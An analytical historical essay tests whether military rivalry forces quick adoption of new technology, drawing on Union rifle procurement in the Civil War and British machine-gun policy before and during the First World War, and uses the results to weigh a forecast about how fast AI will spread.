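# Military resistance to new technology under existential threat

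## What does it mean to say that military rivalry forces adoption?

Armed forces have differed widely in how quickly they adopted new weapons and ways of fighting. In the American Civil War of 1861–65, most Union infantrymen carried muzzle-loading rifles, although faster breech-loading and repeating rifles were already on sale. The British Admiralty resisted grouping merchant ships into escorted convoys until April 1917, while German submarines were sinking the ships that fed the country. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916 but had lost its lead by the late 1930s. France had at least as many tanks as Germany in 1940 but collapsed in six weeks. An older school of historians blames such episodes on conservative generals and admirals. Many later historians argue that the officers often had reasonable grounds to wait, such as an unreliable weapon, a lack of money or the absence of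 a clear enemy.

The dispute now bears on a forecast about artificial intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform economies over decades, as electricity did, however fast the underlying methods improve. They argued that people adopt technology cautiously where mistakes have serious consequences. They surveyed about fifty applications that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them, and found that most still run on simple statistical models that are decades old. Organisations also have to restructure before they benefit from a new tool. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, until they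 redesigned the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of this argument because it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics" that need a deeper analysis. This is a large exclusion, because their remedy for races between companies to deploy unsafe products is a regulator who makes each company bear the costs of its own carelessness, as happened with food, mines and aircraft, and rival states have no regulator above them. Other writers have addressed the military case. Sullivan (2026) argues in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* that strategic competition speeds up adoption, while a 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment lists the barriers that will slow the American armed forces down.

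### The theory behind the claim

The argument that military rivalry forces rapid adoption is much older than AI. The reasoning is that states face the danger of attack, and a state that neglects a superior weapon loses to one that has it. Governments know this, so rivals adopt quickly.

The best-known theoretical source for the claim that military rivalry forces adoption is the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded neorealism. Waltz began from anarchy, by which he meant only that no authority stands above states to protect them. Each state must look after itself, and those that do so badly suffer for it. He compared states to firms in a market. A firm need not understand why a competitor's method works, but if it neither copies the method nor finds one as good, it goes out of business, and the surviving firms come to resemble one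 another. Waltz argued that contending states likewise imitate the military innovations of the most capable country among them, until their weapons and even their strategies begin to look much alike.

Waltz did not say how quickly states would imitate one another, so citing him for the speed of adoption goes beyond his theory. He expected states in similar positions to behave similarly, not identically, and left the differences for other theories to explain. In the version of the logic given by Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, innovation is hard and risky, so copying practices that have already succeeded is the least expensive way to stay competitive. But convincing evidence of military success usually comes from a war, so a government that follows this reasoning will wait until someone else has fought with a new weapon before spending money on it. The theory therefore explains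 why most armies would start late as well as why they end up alike.

Resende-Santos (2007), in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, built on Waltz to explain why countries copy one another's military systems. The Chinese-language article *新精英集团、制度能力与国家的军事效仿行为* (roughly, "New elite groups, institutional capacity and states' military emulation") summarises his core arguments, including that the timing, speed and extent of copying vary with the intensity of the security competition a state faces. This is a more careful claim than "rivalry forces adoption", because it allows a state with no pressing enemy to adopt slowly. The same article reports a test by the political scientist Colin Elman, who compared American and Soviet armoured forces between the world wars. He found that neither rivalry nor the internal workings of military organisations fully accounted for what the two countries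 did, though rivalry accounted for more.

Allan Dafoe, also a political scientist, generalised the argument in a 2015 paper on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops along its own path and shapes society. Critics mostly use the phrase dismissively, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea by name, but Dafoe thought part of it was worth keeping. He proposed that military and economic competition acts as a selection mechanism. Societies are free to organise themselves and their machines in many ways, but some ways produce more wealth and fighting power than others. Groups that choose weaker arrangements lose territory, population or influence to groups that choose stronger ones, or change course to avoid this. Over time, the competitive arrangements survive, whether or not people wanted them.

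Dafoe qualified this by arguing that whether technology looks like a force of its own or the product of local choices depends largely on the scale of analysis. Competition may leave few options open across a continent over a century, but a treasury official or a stubborn inspector of artillery can settle the matter within one war ministry in a single decade. I doubt this would surprise any historian of procurement, but it is easy to forget when using a long-run tendency to forecast the next five years.

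Selection by defeat is also slow and irregular. Waltz remarked that states, unlike firms, seldom die. Between 1871 and 1914 no two of Europe's great powers fought each other, so for more than forty years none could learn from losing to another which new weapons and methods mattered most. In such periods competition can work only through officials' fears about the next war, which can be mistaken. *Engines of Power*, Dafoe's later paper with Ding, also points toward delay, arguing that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer affect military effectiveness in ways that are "broad, delayed" and dependent on productivity gains elsewhere in the economy.

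### A strong form and a weak form

The claim that military rivalry forces adoption can mean two things. The strong version is that every serious rival quickly adopts a decisive technology. The weak version is that competition punishes rivals that lag, and adoption eventually follows, either because those rivals learn or because conquerors replace them.

Austria's experience with the breech-loading rifle shows the difference between the strong and weak forms of the claim. Prussia adopted its breech-loader, the needle gun, in the 1840s. A soldier could fire it several times as fast as a muzzle-loader and reload it lying down. Austria was Prussia's chief rival for the leadership of Germany, and Austrian officers saw the weapon up close in 1864, when the two states fought Denmark as allies. Austria still went to war with Prussia in 1866 using muzzle-loaders, and lost in seven weeks. It turned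 to breech-loaders within a year or so. The rifle was not the only cause of the defeat, since Prussia also mobilised faster and had better infantry tactics. Still, a serious rival had gone some twenty-five years without adopting the breech-loader. This refutes the strong form, at least as a rule without exceptions, and is what one would expect under the weak form.

An army that adopts a technology late and loses a war is evidence against the strong form of the claim, that rivalry makes armed forces adopt quickly, but it supports the weak form, that rivalry punishes those that don't. Arguments about military technology often confuse the two. When a critic of the strong form cites a slow army, its defenders reply that the army suffered for its slowness. This supports only the weak form, because showing that an army should have moved quickly doesn't show that armed forces will.

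Both forms can be defended against any evidence. A defender of the strong form can say that any army slow to adopt was not a serious rival. A fair test therefore has to identify the serious rivals using facts from before the war, such as the size of the army, the state's industry and the war plans on both sides. The weak form is hard to test because "in the end" sets no deadline. It would fail if an armed force ignored a decisive technology, fought a capable enemy who had it, and did no worse for it. Such cases are hard to find, partly because people tend to call a technology decisive only after an armed force has lost to it.

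Whether adoption counts as "fast" also depends on the standard of comparison. Seven years is fast compared with electrification, but Adolf Hitler's armies attacked France in May 1940, a little over seven years after he became chancellor of Germany in January 1933. For a threatened state the relevant measure is the enemy's timetable, and a change that a factory owner would consider fast may come too late. The weak form is compatible with diffusion that takes decades. Only the strong form contradicts what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict if they extended their argument to armies.

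### Adoption, fielding and integration

Much of the disagreement about particular armies comes from using "adoption" for several events. Narayanan and Kapoor define adoption as the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion as the wider process through which its use spreads. For armies, *adoption* is an armed force's decision to use a technology, and *diffusion* is the technology's spread through that force or from one force to others.

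After deciding to adopt a technology, an armed force must still field and integrate it to get the benefit. *Fielding* means buying the technology and issuing it to units. *Integration* means changing organisation, training and *doctrine*, the force's official teaching on how to fight, so that units get the technology's full effect. An army can field a weapon in large numbers without integrating it, much as factory owners could install electric motors but keep a building laid out for steam. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* cites the scholars Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff for a similar point, that major military change occurs when new technology is combined with organisational restructuring.

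In twentieth-century land warfare, integration mostly meant *combined arms*, which is fighting with infantry, artillery, tanks, engineers and aircraft so that each covers the others' weaknesses. Tanks can cross ground where machine guns stop infantry, but their crews see poorly, and hidden anti-tank guns can destroy them. Infantry can find and clear those guns. Artillery can suppress the defenders while both advance, but it cannot hold the ground afterwards. To act within minutes of each other, these arms need radios, rehearsals and officers who understand one another's work, which an army does not get just by acquiring tanks.

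The size of the unit that owns the weapon also matters. A *battalion* has roughly 500 to 1,000 soldiers. Several battalions form a regiment or brigade, and several of those form a *division*, which typically had 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers in the world wars. A division is usually the smallest formation with enough artillery, engineers and supply troops to fight independently for some time. A *corps* groups two or more divisions, and an army groups several corps. These sizes vary: Civil War formations were smaller, and the Soviet tank corps of 1942 was closer in size to other countries' divisions. Whether a country spreads its tanks among infantry battalions or gathers them into armoured divisions is good evidence of what it expects them to do.

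An *adoption lag* is the time between a technology becoming usable and an armed force fielding or integrating it. Fielding and integration can happen many years apart, so the date of one is a poor guide to the date of the other.

### What to ask of each case

Comparing a rifle in 1861 with a tank in 1940 requires putting the same questions to both.

1. When was the technology usable? An inventor's patent is too early a date, and so is a prototype that works on a dry day with its designer standing by. The tanks that Britain sent into action on the Somme in September 1916 moved at about walking pace, and many broke down before they reached the German lines. Usable should mean that industry could make the thing in quantity and ordinary soldiers could keep it working.
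2. How near was the threat? An *existential threat* is a danger that the state will be conquered, broken up or starved into surrender. What counts is what the government believed at the time, which its budgets and war plans show better than its speeches.
3. When did the force field it, and in what numbers? Fifty machines at a testing ground are not the same as fifty in every division.
4. When did the force integrate it? This is the hardest date to fix, because manuals often describe methods that the troops have never practised.
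5. What caused the delay, and what ended it? Shortage of money, unreliable machinery, quarrels between branches and plain disbelief are different causes. If a lost battle ended the delay, that suggests the weak form. If the mere approach of an enemy was enough, the strong form gains some support.

The claim that military rivalry forces adoption applies only when a dangerous rival is near, so slowness to adopt when nobody expects a war neither confirms nor refutes it. Britain is the standard example. From 1919 its armed services had to plan their spending on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. In 1928 the government made this Ten Year Rule renew itself continually, and it dropped the rule only in 1932. A British failure to buy new tanks in 1925 therefore reflects a treasury that saw no enemy. It may even have been sensible, since tanks were improving quickly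 and a large purchase would soon have been outdated. A failure to buy them in 1937, when Germany was rearming, would count against the claim.

An army that goes without money, experiments or trained crews in quiet years will adopt new technology more slowly when the danger returns. For the same reason, it helps to distinguish *peacetime innovation* from *wartime adaptation*, which an armed force makes in response to combat. Rivalry may press equally hard in both situations, but in peacetime generals have to guess what will work because they have no combat to show them their mistakes.

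## Why did the Union Army fight the Civil War mostly with muzzle-loading rifles?

The Union infantry's standard rifle loaded from the front. A soldier poured powder down the barrel, pushed a bullet after it with a ramrod and set a percussion cap, a small copper primer that fired the charge when the hammer struck it. A trained man could fire at most three times a minute, according to the publisher's description of Bilby's *A Revolution in Arms*, a history of the first repeating rifles.

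A breech-loader opens at the rear of the barrel, so the soldier needs no ramrod and can reload lying down or on horseback. The Sharps was a single-shot breech-loader. Early breech-loaders leaked hot gas where the breech closed, which fouled the mechanism and weakened the shot. Inventors fixed this with a metal cartridge case that swelled to seal the gap when the powder burned. A metal case could also hold powder, bullet and primer in one piece, which made magazine rifles practical. In the Spencer and the Henry, a spring pushed cartridges along a tube inside the weapon, and the soldier worked a lever to load the next one.

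*Scientific American* claimed in March 1864 that a soldier could fire a breech-loader at least five times as often as a muzzle-loader, even if he made every movement deliberately. That would be about fifteen shots a minute, which is believable for a Spencer but generous for a single-shot rifle. The magazine was campaigning for the breech-loader, and it gave no measurements for its claim that ten times as many of the shots would hit. *Federal Ammunition for Civil War Breechloading Carbines and Rifles* (Thomas 1998) reprints the editorial and much of the official correspondence.

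### Ripley's Ordnance Department

The Ordnance Department, the army bureau that made and bought weapons, had looked at breech-loaders before the war. John Floyd, who became Secretary of War in March 1857, favoured them, and *Reverse trapdoor musket conversions* (Hull, 2022) describes a 100-round test that the department ran at his urging that month. Congress later voted $25,000 to convert old muskets. James Ripley, who became Chief of Ordnance in April 1861, was one of the officers who examined the competing designs, according to Scientific American's *Trial of Breech-Loading Arms*. In the ten years before the war, the department bought about 9,140 breech-loaders for experiments and for mounted troops.

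Ripley was 66 when he took over. He ran the government armory at Springfield, Massachusetts, from 1841 to 1854, and under him it began making muskets by machine with largely interchangeable parts. Springfield had almost all of the Union's capacity to make muskets in 1861, after Confederate forces seized the machinery of the other national armory, at Harpers Ferry, in April. Roche (1949) found in *The Acquisition and Use of Foreign Shoulder Arms by the Union Army* that the Union states held fewer than 50,000 new muskets when the fighting began, and that only one private factory, Samuel Colt's, could produce arms in quantity.

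In notes dated 11 June 1861, Ripley complained of the "vast variety of the new inventions", each with advocates pressing the government to buy it. Every new pattern needed its own ammunition, and he wanted the department to refuse untried arms. He also doubted the sellers' promises, since few contractors, he wrote, could even prepare to manufacture in less than a year, and Colt himself wanted six months before his first delivery.

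Six months later the War Department asked Ripley about the Spencer and the Henry. In his letter of 9 December, he called them too heavy when loaded and objected to their special ammunition. He wondered whether the cartridges would survive being carried on horseback and whether the magazine spring would last. He added that the government had already ordered nearly 73,000 breech-loading rifles and carbines (short rifles, usually for cavalry) for $2.25 million, or about $31 each. A commission that reviewed arms contracts in 1862 thought $16 a fair price for a muzzle-loader.

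The officers who tested the two repeaters had reported favourably and suggested buying enough for a trial by troops in the field. Ripley agreed that only such a trial could settle the guns' value, but he advised against both offers and did not propose a trial batch, which weakened his argument.

Secretary of War Simon Cameron overrode him within three weeks and ordered 10,000 Spencer rifles on 26 December. By the end of May 1862 the company had not delivered one, and the commission, led by Joseph Holt, cut the order to 7,500. The first rifles arrived on 31 December 1862, a year after the order, and the last on 29 June 1863. The department ordered 11,000 Spencer carbines two weeks later.

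Abraham Lincoln took a personal interest in repeating rifles. Franson (2009), reviewing *Lincoln and the Tools of War*, quotes a scene from the early summer of 1861 in which the president crosses the White House lawn carrying one, probably a Henry. Lincoln also fired a Spencer and liked it (The Washington Times, 2014). In September 1863 the administration removed Ripley.

Policy toward the infantry barely changed under his successor, George Ramsay. The department did begin planning its own copper cartridge factory in October 1863, and in May 1864 it decided to buy every weapon the Spencer factory could make until September 1865. The larger change came under Alexander Dyer, who replaced Ramsay in the autumn of 1864. In his annual report that October, he recommended breech-loaders for the infantry as well as the cavalry, and proposed making them in the national armories once tests had shown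 which model was best.

### What the army bought

| Weapons | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle-loaders made at Springfield | Whole war | About 802,000, including more than 276,000 in 1864 | Raber and colleagues |
| Muzzle-loaders of the Springfield pattern, from private contractors | Whole war | About 670,000 | Raber and colleagues |
| European shoulder arms, nearly all muzzle-loaders | First fifteen months | About 726,000 | Raber and colleagues |
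| European shoulder arms, nearly all muzzle-loaders | Whole war | About 1,048,000 | Roche |
| Breech-loaders of all makes | Delivered by the end of 1861 | Almost 19,000 | Thomas |
| Breech-loaders of all makes | January 1861 to June 1866 | More than 427,000 | Thomas |

The Springfield figures come from *Conservative Innovators and Military Small Arms* (Raber, Malone and colleagues, 1989), a history of the armory written for the National Park Service. Its estimate of the armory's share implies a total of about three million shoulder arms. Roughly one in seven were breech-loaders, and repeaters were rarer still. In August 1864 the Ordnance Office counted 33,652 repeaters among its purchases: 20,182 Spencer carbines, 11,470 Spencer rifles and 2,000 Henrys.

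Ripley's department bought too many breech-loaders to have opposed them on principle. It bought them steadily for cavalry, including 1,140 carbines that Ripley approved the same month he advised against the repeaters. The dispute is about arms for the infantry, who did most of the fighting.

### The case against Ripley

Robert Bruce's *Lincoln and the Tools of War* (1956, reissued 1989) describes Lincoln struggling against red tape to get modern weapons to his soldiers, and makes Ripley, the Chief of Ordnance, the villain. According to Perlego's summary of the book, Ripley expected a short war and did not want expensive arms left over when it ended. Later writers have gone further. According to HistoryNet, Ripley responded to every invention by declaring the existing weapon good enough, and claimed that repeaters would make soldiers waste ammunition faster than the army could resupply it.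 Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Civil War Ordnance Bureaus* suggests that earlier attention to breech-loaders and repeaters might have won the war in two or three years instead of four.

Ripley's defenders point to the emergency of 1861. Raber and colleagues, drawing on Carl Davis's book *Arming the Union*, argue that the standard rifle-musket had greater range, power and accuracy than most breech-loaders, many of which still leaked gas. Industry could not yet mass-produce good metal cartridges. The government would also have owed royalties on patented designs, and any change of model would have interrupted production at Springfield. The army had learned this in the 1850s, when a new musket required drastic changes to the armories' machinery. According to Roche, the resulting shortage did not end until 1864. Thomas adds that Ripley did not know whether he would need 75,000 weapons or a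 million.

Holt's commission is important evidence in Ripley's defence because it had no stake in his reputation. It criticised the prices the War Department had paid, but it agreed with him that the army was using too many types of weapon. It recommended buying no more than 1,000 of any new pattern until troops had tried it, a stricter limit than Cameron's Spencer order but a looser one than Ripley's refusal.

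### Testing the defence against the figures

The case for relying on muzzle-loaders is strong for 1861 and 1862. By the end of 1861 contractors had delivered only about a quarter of the breech-loaders on order, and Spencer had delivered none. A bolder Chief of Ordnance could have signed more contracts, but he could not have got many more rifles to soldiers in time for the campaigns of 1862. Many European muzzle-loaders were poor, but they were available, and Roche found that about two-thirds of the Union troops at Shiloh, in April 1862, carried them.

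The argument from shortage is much weaker after that. Purchases from Europe had nearly stopped by the second half of 1862 because American production had caught up. In the year to June 1864 the department acquired 622,910 small arms for foot soldiers and issued 291,506. Ripley had hoped to avoid a surplus of new weapons, but the department was now building up one of muzzle-loaders while breech-loaders remained scarce. It no longer had to arm men in a hurry, so it could have moved some contracts to breech-loaders without changing Springfield's machines.

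Factory capacity still limited the supply of repeaters. Spencer delivered its first 7,500 rifles at about 1,250 a month. In August 1864 the department expected 1,500 repeaters that month, rising to 7,000 in December and staying near that level through the following summer. Of the 78,100 repeaters then under contract, 57,000 were due in 1865, and the main Confederate army surrendered that April. Larger orders in early 1862 would probably have brought this growth forward by a year or more, since manufacturers expand when they have buyers. Tens of thousands of infantrymen could then have had repeaters by 1864, but the factories could not have equipped the whole army.

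Similarly, Ripley was right that ammunition supply was a real obstacle, but the shortage was partly a result of the department not having ordered more sooner. The department allowed 1,000 cartridges a year for each repeater and 500 for each single-shot breech-loader, so its planners expected faster fire to double consumption, not to multiply it by seven. In August 1864 contractors were delivering 686,000 copper cartridges a week when 792,500 were needed, and another 100,000 men with repeaters would have needed about 1.9 million more a week. Yet the department expected deliveries to reach 1.45 million a week by early October, about double the August rate, simply because it had placed more orders.

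Ripley could have sought a trial of breech-loaders in a few regiments in 1861 without endangering the supply of ordinary rifles. That year Cadmus Wilcox, an American officer who became a Confederate general, wrote that a few regiments with breech-loaders, used at the critical moment of a battle, "could not fail to be decisive". The 7,500 Spencers from the first contract would have armed about seven full-strength regiments. Ripley's failure to seek such a trial is the best-supported charge against him.

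### Would faster rifles have changed the fighting?

The defence also relies on the muzzle-loader's longer range, but the historian Earl Hess's work weakens this argument. The rifle-musket was effective to about 500 yards, against 100 for the older smoothbore, but Hess (2008), in *The Rifle Musket in Civil War Combat*, argued, contrary to many earlier writers, that it had not transformed the battlefield. According to HistoryNet's review of the book, one of his reasons was that woods, hills and other obstacles kept most soldiers from using the extra range. The men also had little training in judging distance, which they needed because the bullet flew in a high arc. Hess (2015), in *Civil War Infantry Tactics*, extended the argument to close formations, which he thought long-range rifle fire had not made obsolete.

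If Hess is right that soldiers mostly fired at short range, infantry would have lost little by trading range for faster fire. They would not have needed the long-range accuracy that Raber and colleagues cited in Ripley's favour.

Hess took many of his distances from letters and reports by the same men he describes as poor judges of distance, a weakness that *Rifles and ranges* (2008) repeats from another reviewer. Random errors would make his averages less precise without necessarily shifting them, but if the men tended to underestimate distances, battles would look closer than they were.

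His findings on range do not show how much a higher rate of fire would have mattered. At short range, a regiment that could shoot several times as fast should have had a large advantage, especially in defence, provided the men aimed and had enough cartridges. It is much less certain that this would have shortened the war by a year or more, because a broken enemy still had to be pursued, and Union commanders often failed to do this for reasons unrelated to their rifles.

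### Rivalry and the rifle

Prussia had chosen the needle gun in peacetime, with one state in control of the design, but Thomas notes that only part of its infantry carried it by 1860. Prussia spread the change over about two decades. Ripley's critics wanted the Union to make a similar change during a war, while its army was growing from about 16,000 regulars to hundreds of thousands of men. The comparison is a better excuse for the Union's slowness after 1861 than for the department's choices in the 1850s, when it had time to prepare.

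The threat to the Union counts as existential here because secession would have broken up the state. Single-shot breech-loaders were usable by 1861, at least for cavalry, and repeaters by the first half of 1863, when a factory could supply them in thousands. The army fielded both during the war but integrated neither into its infantry. It made a single-shot breech-loader its standard infantry arm in 1866, about five years after the type became usable.

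The danger of defeat made the Union buy weapons faster, but it bought whatever was available soonest. The Union also had no rival with a better weapon to copy, as Waltz's theory requires. Confederate infantry carried much the same muzzle-loaders, and the Confederacy had less industry to make anything newer. No Union army lost a battle because the enemy's infantry had repeaters, so Union generals never got the kind of proof that Austria's generals got in 1866. The delay ended after soldiers had used the new weapons successfully and factories could make them.

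The army repeated the pattern in peacetime, long after Ripley had gone. It kept single-shot rifles as its standard for more than 25 years, although repeaters were on sale throughout. Money was short, and Springfield's officers preferred designs close to the musket they knew how to make. Raber and colleagues conclude that only the spread of magazine rifles through foreign armies made the change a priority. Congress gave final approval to a magazine rifle in 1893.

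## Were European armies slow to take up the machine gun?

European armies were buying machine guns that could fire several hundred rounds a minute while American infantrymen still carried single-shot rifles. By 1914 all the great powers had machine guns in similar numbers. The armies took much longer to learn how to use them, and historians disagree about how much the generals were to blame.

Richard Gatling, an American inventor, patented his gun in 1862, during the Civil War. The operator turned a crank that carried a ring of barrels past the loading mechanism, so the rate of fire depended on how fast he turned it. Hiram Maxim, also American-born, got rid of the crank in 1883–84. His gun used the energy of each shot to throw out the empty case and load the next cartridge, and it kept firing for as long as the gunner pressed the trigger. Paul Cornish of the Imperial War Museum writes in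 *Machine Gun* (1914-1918-online, 2015) that small-calibre smokeless cartridges, which appeared in the late 1880s, greatly increased the weapon's military value.

The British Army bought machine guns early. According to the Royal Green Jackets Museum, Sir Garnet Wolseley ordered 120 Maxim guns in October 1888, and the School of Musketry at Hythe ran its first course on them the next year. British troops then used them in Africa against enemies who attacked in dense masses over open ground, as at Omdurman in the Sudan in 1898.

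### South Africa and Manchuria

The Boers, whom Britain fought in South Africa from 1899 to 1902, fired from cover and gave British machine gunners few massed targets, as Kenny (2017) explains in *The Development of Machine Gun Doctrine During the First World War*, drawing on the historian Spencer Jones. At the Modder River, Boer pom-poms (small automatic cannon) destroyed the Scots Guards' machine guns in under five minutes. The Maxim guns also jammed often. Many British officers concluded that the machine gun was useful in attack only against massed enemies. In 1901 a committee set up to assess machine guns and pom-poms did not discuss machine guns at all.

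The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 was a better guide to a European war, because both sides had modern weapons. General Sir Ian Hamilton, a British observer with the Japanese, reported that one entrenched position with a machine gun had beaten off five Russian attacks, and passed on an unconfirmed story of a thousand dead in front of it. Another British officer described how the Japanese brought two mountain guns up to rifle range to destroy a single Russian machine gun. Major Joseph Kuhn, an American observer, wanted his army to give the weapon "serious and prompt consideration".

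However, the Japanese kept taking Russian trenches by assault, and they won the war. European officers mostly concluded that machine guns increased attackers' casualties but that determined infantry could still succeed, which was a fair account of what had happened in Manchuria. They gave less thought to how many victories with such losses an army could sustain.

### The allotments of 1914

In August 1914 a British division had 24 machine guns, two for each of its twelve battalions. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, a German division also had 24 at full strength, which is six for each of its four regiments, or two a battalion. Few divisions had all of them in the field, and the eight most heavily involved in the Battle of the Marne that September averaged fifteen. Cornish puts France on a similar scale, which implies about two guns a battalion there too. The Germans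 also had some six-gun detachments outside the regiments, but these did not change the ratio much.

David Lloyd George, who became Britain's Minister of Munitions in 1915, helped to spread the belief that Germany had far more machine guns. In his war memoirs, republished by Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2026), he claimed that the Germans were arming their troops with sixteen guns a battalion. Cornish calls the belief a myth and traces it to how the two armies organised their guns. The German guns belonged to the regiment, so its commander could group all six where they would do most damage, while British battalions kept their pairs. British soldiers who met six guns firing together assumed that the Germans had more. Britain was behind in organisation, but it had about as many guns for the size of its army as its rivals.

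### The School of Musketry's request

In 1909 the School of Musketry asked for six machine guns per battalion instead of two. Sir James Edmonds, the official British historian of the war, wrote that the request failed for lack of money. The historian Dominick Graham called this too simple. According to Kenny, Graham found that a War Office finance official had offered more guns to the Chief of the General Staff, Sir William Nicholson, who turned them down. The General Staff thought the extra guns unnecessary.

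The sums involved support Graham. Four more guns for each of the 72 infantry battalions in six divisions would have meant 288 guns. At about £165 each, the price Lloyd George gives for the first wartime orders, they would have cost about £48,000. Vickers, the main British manufacturer, could make ten to twelve a week in 1914 and would have needed about six months. Crews, horses and ammunition would have added to the cost, as would equipping battalions outside those divisions. The army also had some reason to wait, because it was about to replace the Maxim with the lighter Vickers gun. But by 1914 that reason had gone, and each battalion was still allotted two guns.

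Major Norman McMahon, the school's chief instructor, turned to the rifle instead. In a trial, 150 second-class shots had scored more hits than 100 marksmen, and he concluded that volume of fire mattered more than accuracy. If the army would not buy more machine guns, he wrote, it must train every soldier to become "a human machine gun". The infantry learned to fire fifteen aimed shots a minute, far more than other European armies expected.

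Rapid rifle fire was a better substitute for extra machine guns than it sounds. Cornish puts the practical rate of a machine gun in rapid fire at about 250 rounds a minute, so four extra guns would have added about 1,000 rounds a minute to a battalion whose 800 or so riflemen could together fire 12,000. But a few men with a machine gun could fire from a small, protected position, and their fire depended much less on years of practice. Between late August and the end of December 1914, the army lost more than 95,000 officers and men killed, wounded or missing, and the recruits who replaced them could not shoot like regulars.

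McMahon had foreseen this. He wanted each battalion to have eight light automatic weapons, simple enough for half-trained soldiers to use and light enough to carry forward in an attack. Hardly any army had such weapons in service. The American-designed Lewis gun then became available, but in 1912 the War Office rejected it for land service because it did not want to add another type of arm. Ripley had made the same objection to new rifles fifty years earlier.

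### Faith in the bayonet

John Ellis, in *The Social History of the Machine Gun* (1975), and Tim Travers, in *The Killing Ground* (1987), explained such decisions by officers' beliefs about war. Ellis argued that officers from a pre-industrial elite wanted courage and the individual soldier to remain decisive, and so ignored a machine that threatened both. Travers described an army that expected discipline and the offensive spirit to carry men through modern fire.

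There is good evidence that some British officers resisted the machine gun. At a staff conference in 1910, Brigadier General Lancelot Kiggell argued that armies won battles with the bayonet, "or by the fear of it". Captain R.V.K. Applin published a book on machine-gun tactics that year, and a general later told him that he had advised the War Office to put it away for ten years. Lieutenant Edward Spears, a cavalry officer, set up six Maxims on manoeuvres and reported that he had wiped out his own brigade several times over. His brigadier accused him of lacking the cavalry spirit and made him walk back to barracks.

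Other stories are less reliable. Christopher Baker-Carr, who founded the army's machine-gun school in France, recalled that before the war colonels told their machine-gun officers to take "the damned things to a flank and hide 'em". The historian Stephen Badsey retells a version of this story but admits that it may be apocryphal. The advice was also sound, since Applin taught gunners to conceal their guns and open fire by surprise.

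Several generals also spoke up for the weapon. At the staff conference of 1909, Archibald Murray, Henry Rawlinson and Douglas Haig all called for better machine-gun training, and in 1910 Edmund Allenby predicted an enormous future for the gun. Rawlinson valued the "sustained rattle" of a machine gun for its effect on morale, which he thought out of proportion to the damage the gun did. Belief in the importance of morale affected what officers wanted machine guns for, but did not necessarily make them hostile to the weapon. This fits Travers's argument better than Ellis's.

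The military historian John Terraine, who defended Haig, drew attention to the army's wider shortages. *Understanding* (Terraine, 1991) notes that in September 1914 British troops on the river Aisne faced trench mortars and hand grenades, which they did not have, and far stronger heavy artillery than their own. A prejudice against machine guns cannot explain the lack of mortars, but it might be one part of a general failure to prepare for trench fighting, which would not have surprised Travers.

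### Factories and Kitchener's "luxury"

The War Office ordered 1,792 Vickers guns in August and September 1914 for delivery by June 1915, but the firm had delivered only 1,022 by then. In the first winter of the war, factory capacity held the army back more than generals' opinions did. Yet the War Office could have expanded that capacity sooner by ordering more. The War Office and the Admiralty together ordered fewer than 2,000 Lewis guns, and the Birmingham Small Arms Company, which made them, needed far larger orders to justify extending its plant. Lloyd George's ministry ordered 10,000. A new production line took nine to twelve months to set up, so cautious ordering in autumn 1914 led to a shortage the following summer.

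The best-known evidence of reluctance dates from 26 July 1915, when Eric Geddes, who ran gun production for the Ministry of Munitions, asked Lord Kitchener, the Secretary of State for War, how many machine guns and rifles he would need over the next nine months. Geddes wrote down Kitchener's answer that two machine guns a battalion was the minimum, four the maximum, and anything above four a luxury. Kitchener initialled the paper, and the memoirs of David Lloyd George, then Minister of Munitions, include a facsimile of it. Lloyd George told Geddes to square Kitchener's maximum, double the result and then double it again, which came to 64 a battalion.

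The memorandum is good evidence that Kitchener accepted these figures, though Geddes worded it and the story comes from two men who wanted credit for overruling Kitchener. Kitchener had first said he wanted as many rifles and machine guns as the factories could make. Geddes reckoned a Vickers gun took as much effort to make as thirteen rifles, so raising the allotment from four guns to sixteen would have meant 156 fewer rifles for each battalion at a time when both weapons were scarce.

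Kitchener's estimate was badly wrong but caused little delay. The ministry had ordered 12,000 Vickers guns a week earlier, and in November the War Office raised its own requirement to sixteen a battalion. Even if he had asked for sixteen in June, the 1,330 machine guns then in service would have equipped only 83 battalions, about seven divisions. Some of the pressure for more guns came from the army rather than from politicians. Hansard's *Machine Guns* records Harold Tennant, the junior war minister, telling Parliament that Sir John French, the commander in France, had asked for more within the first ten months of the war.

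### The remark attributed to Haig

Haig is supposed to have called the machine gun "a much over-rated weapon" and to have thought a battalion amply supplied with a pair of them, but the evidence for this is weak. Baker-Carr quoted it in his memoirs but attributed it only to "one army commander". Basil Liddell Hart, a military writer and critic of Haig, asked him for the name and then identified Haig in a history published in 1930. When a journalist challenged him in 1934, Liddell Hart revealed that Baker-Carr was his source. In *Exorcising the Haig Trauma*, a 1963 letter to The Spectator, a reader still cited Liddell Hart to insist that Haig had put the remark in writing, and rejected Terraine's suggestion that it might have been petulance.

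In April 1915 headquarters asked its commanders about a plan to group machine guns into companies. Kenny found Haig's reply in the papers of George Lindsay, an instructor who worked with Baker-Carr. Haig opposed forming the companies until each battalion had more than four guns, and said that experience had shown "at least four" to be necessary. General Horace Smith-Dorrien, who commanded the other British army in France, replied that they could not have too many machine guns. Colonel Frederick Maurice, a staff officer, questioned whether the army could train such companies in the middle of a war.

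Historians should stop using the quotation. Baker-Carr described a slightly different proposal, to raise the allotment from two guns to four, so Haig could conceivably have written another minute. But nobody has produced one, and it would contradict the surviving letter. Haig's biographer Gary Sheffield also regards Baker-Carr as a hostile witness, because Haig had rejected Baker-Carr's scheme for reorganising the guns.

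### From two guns to the barrage

| Year | Machine guns made in Britain | Scale of issue or planning |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 287 | Two a battalion |
| 1915 | 6,102 | Four a battalion from the summer; sixteen required from November |
| 1916 | 33,507 | Sixteen, then rising in stages |
| 1917 | 79,746 | Still rising |
| 1918 | 120,864 | Equivalent to almost 64 a battalion |

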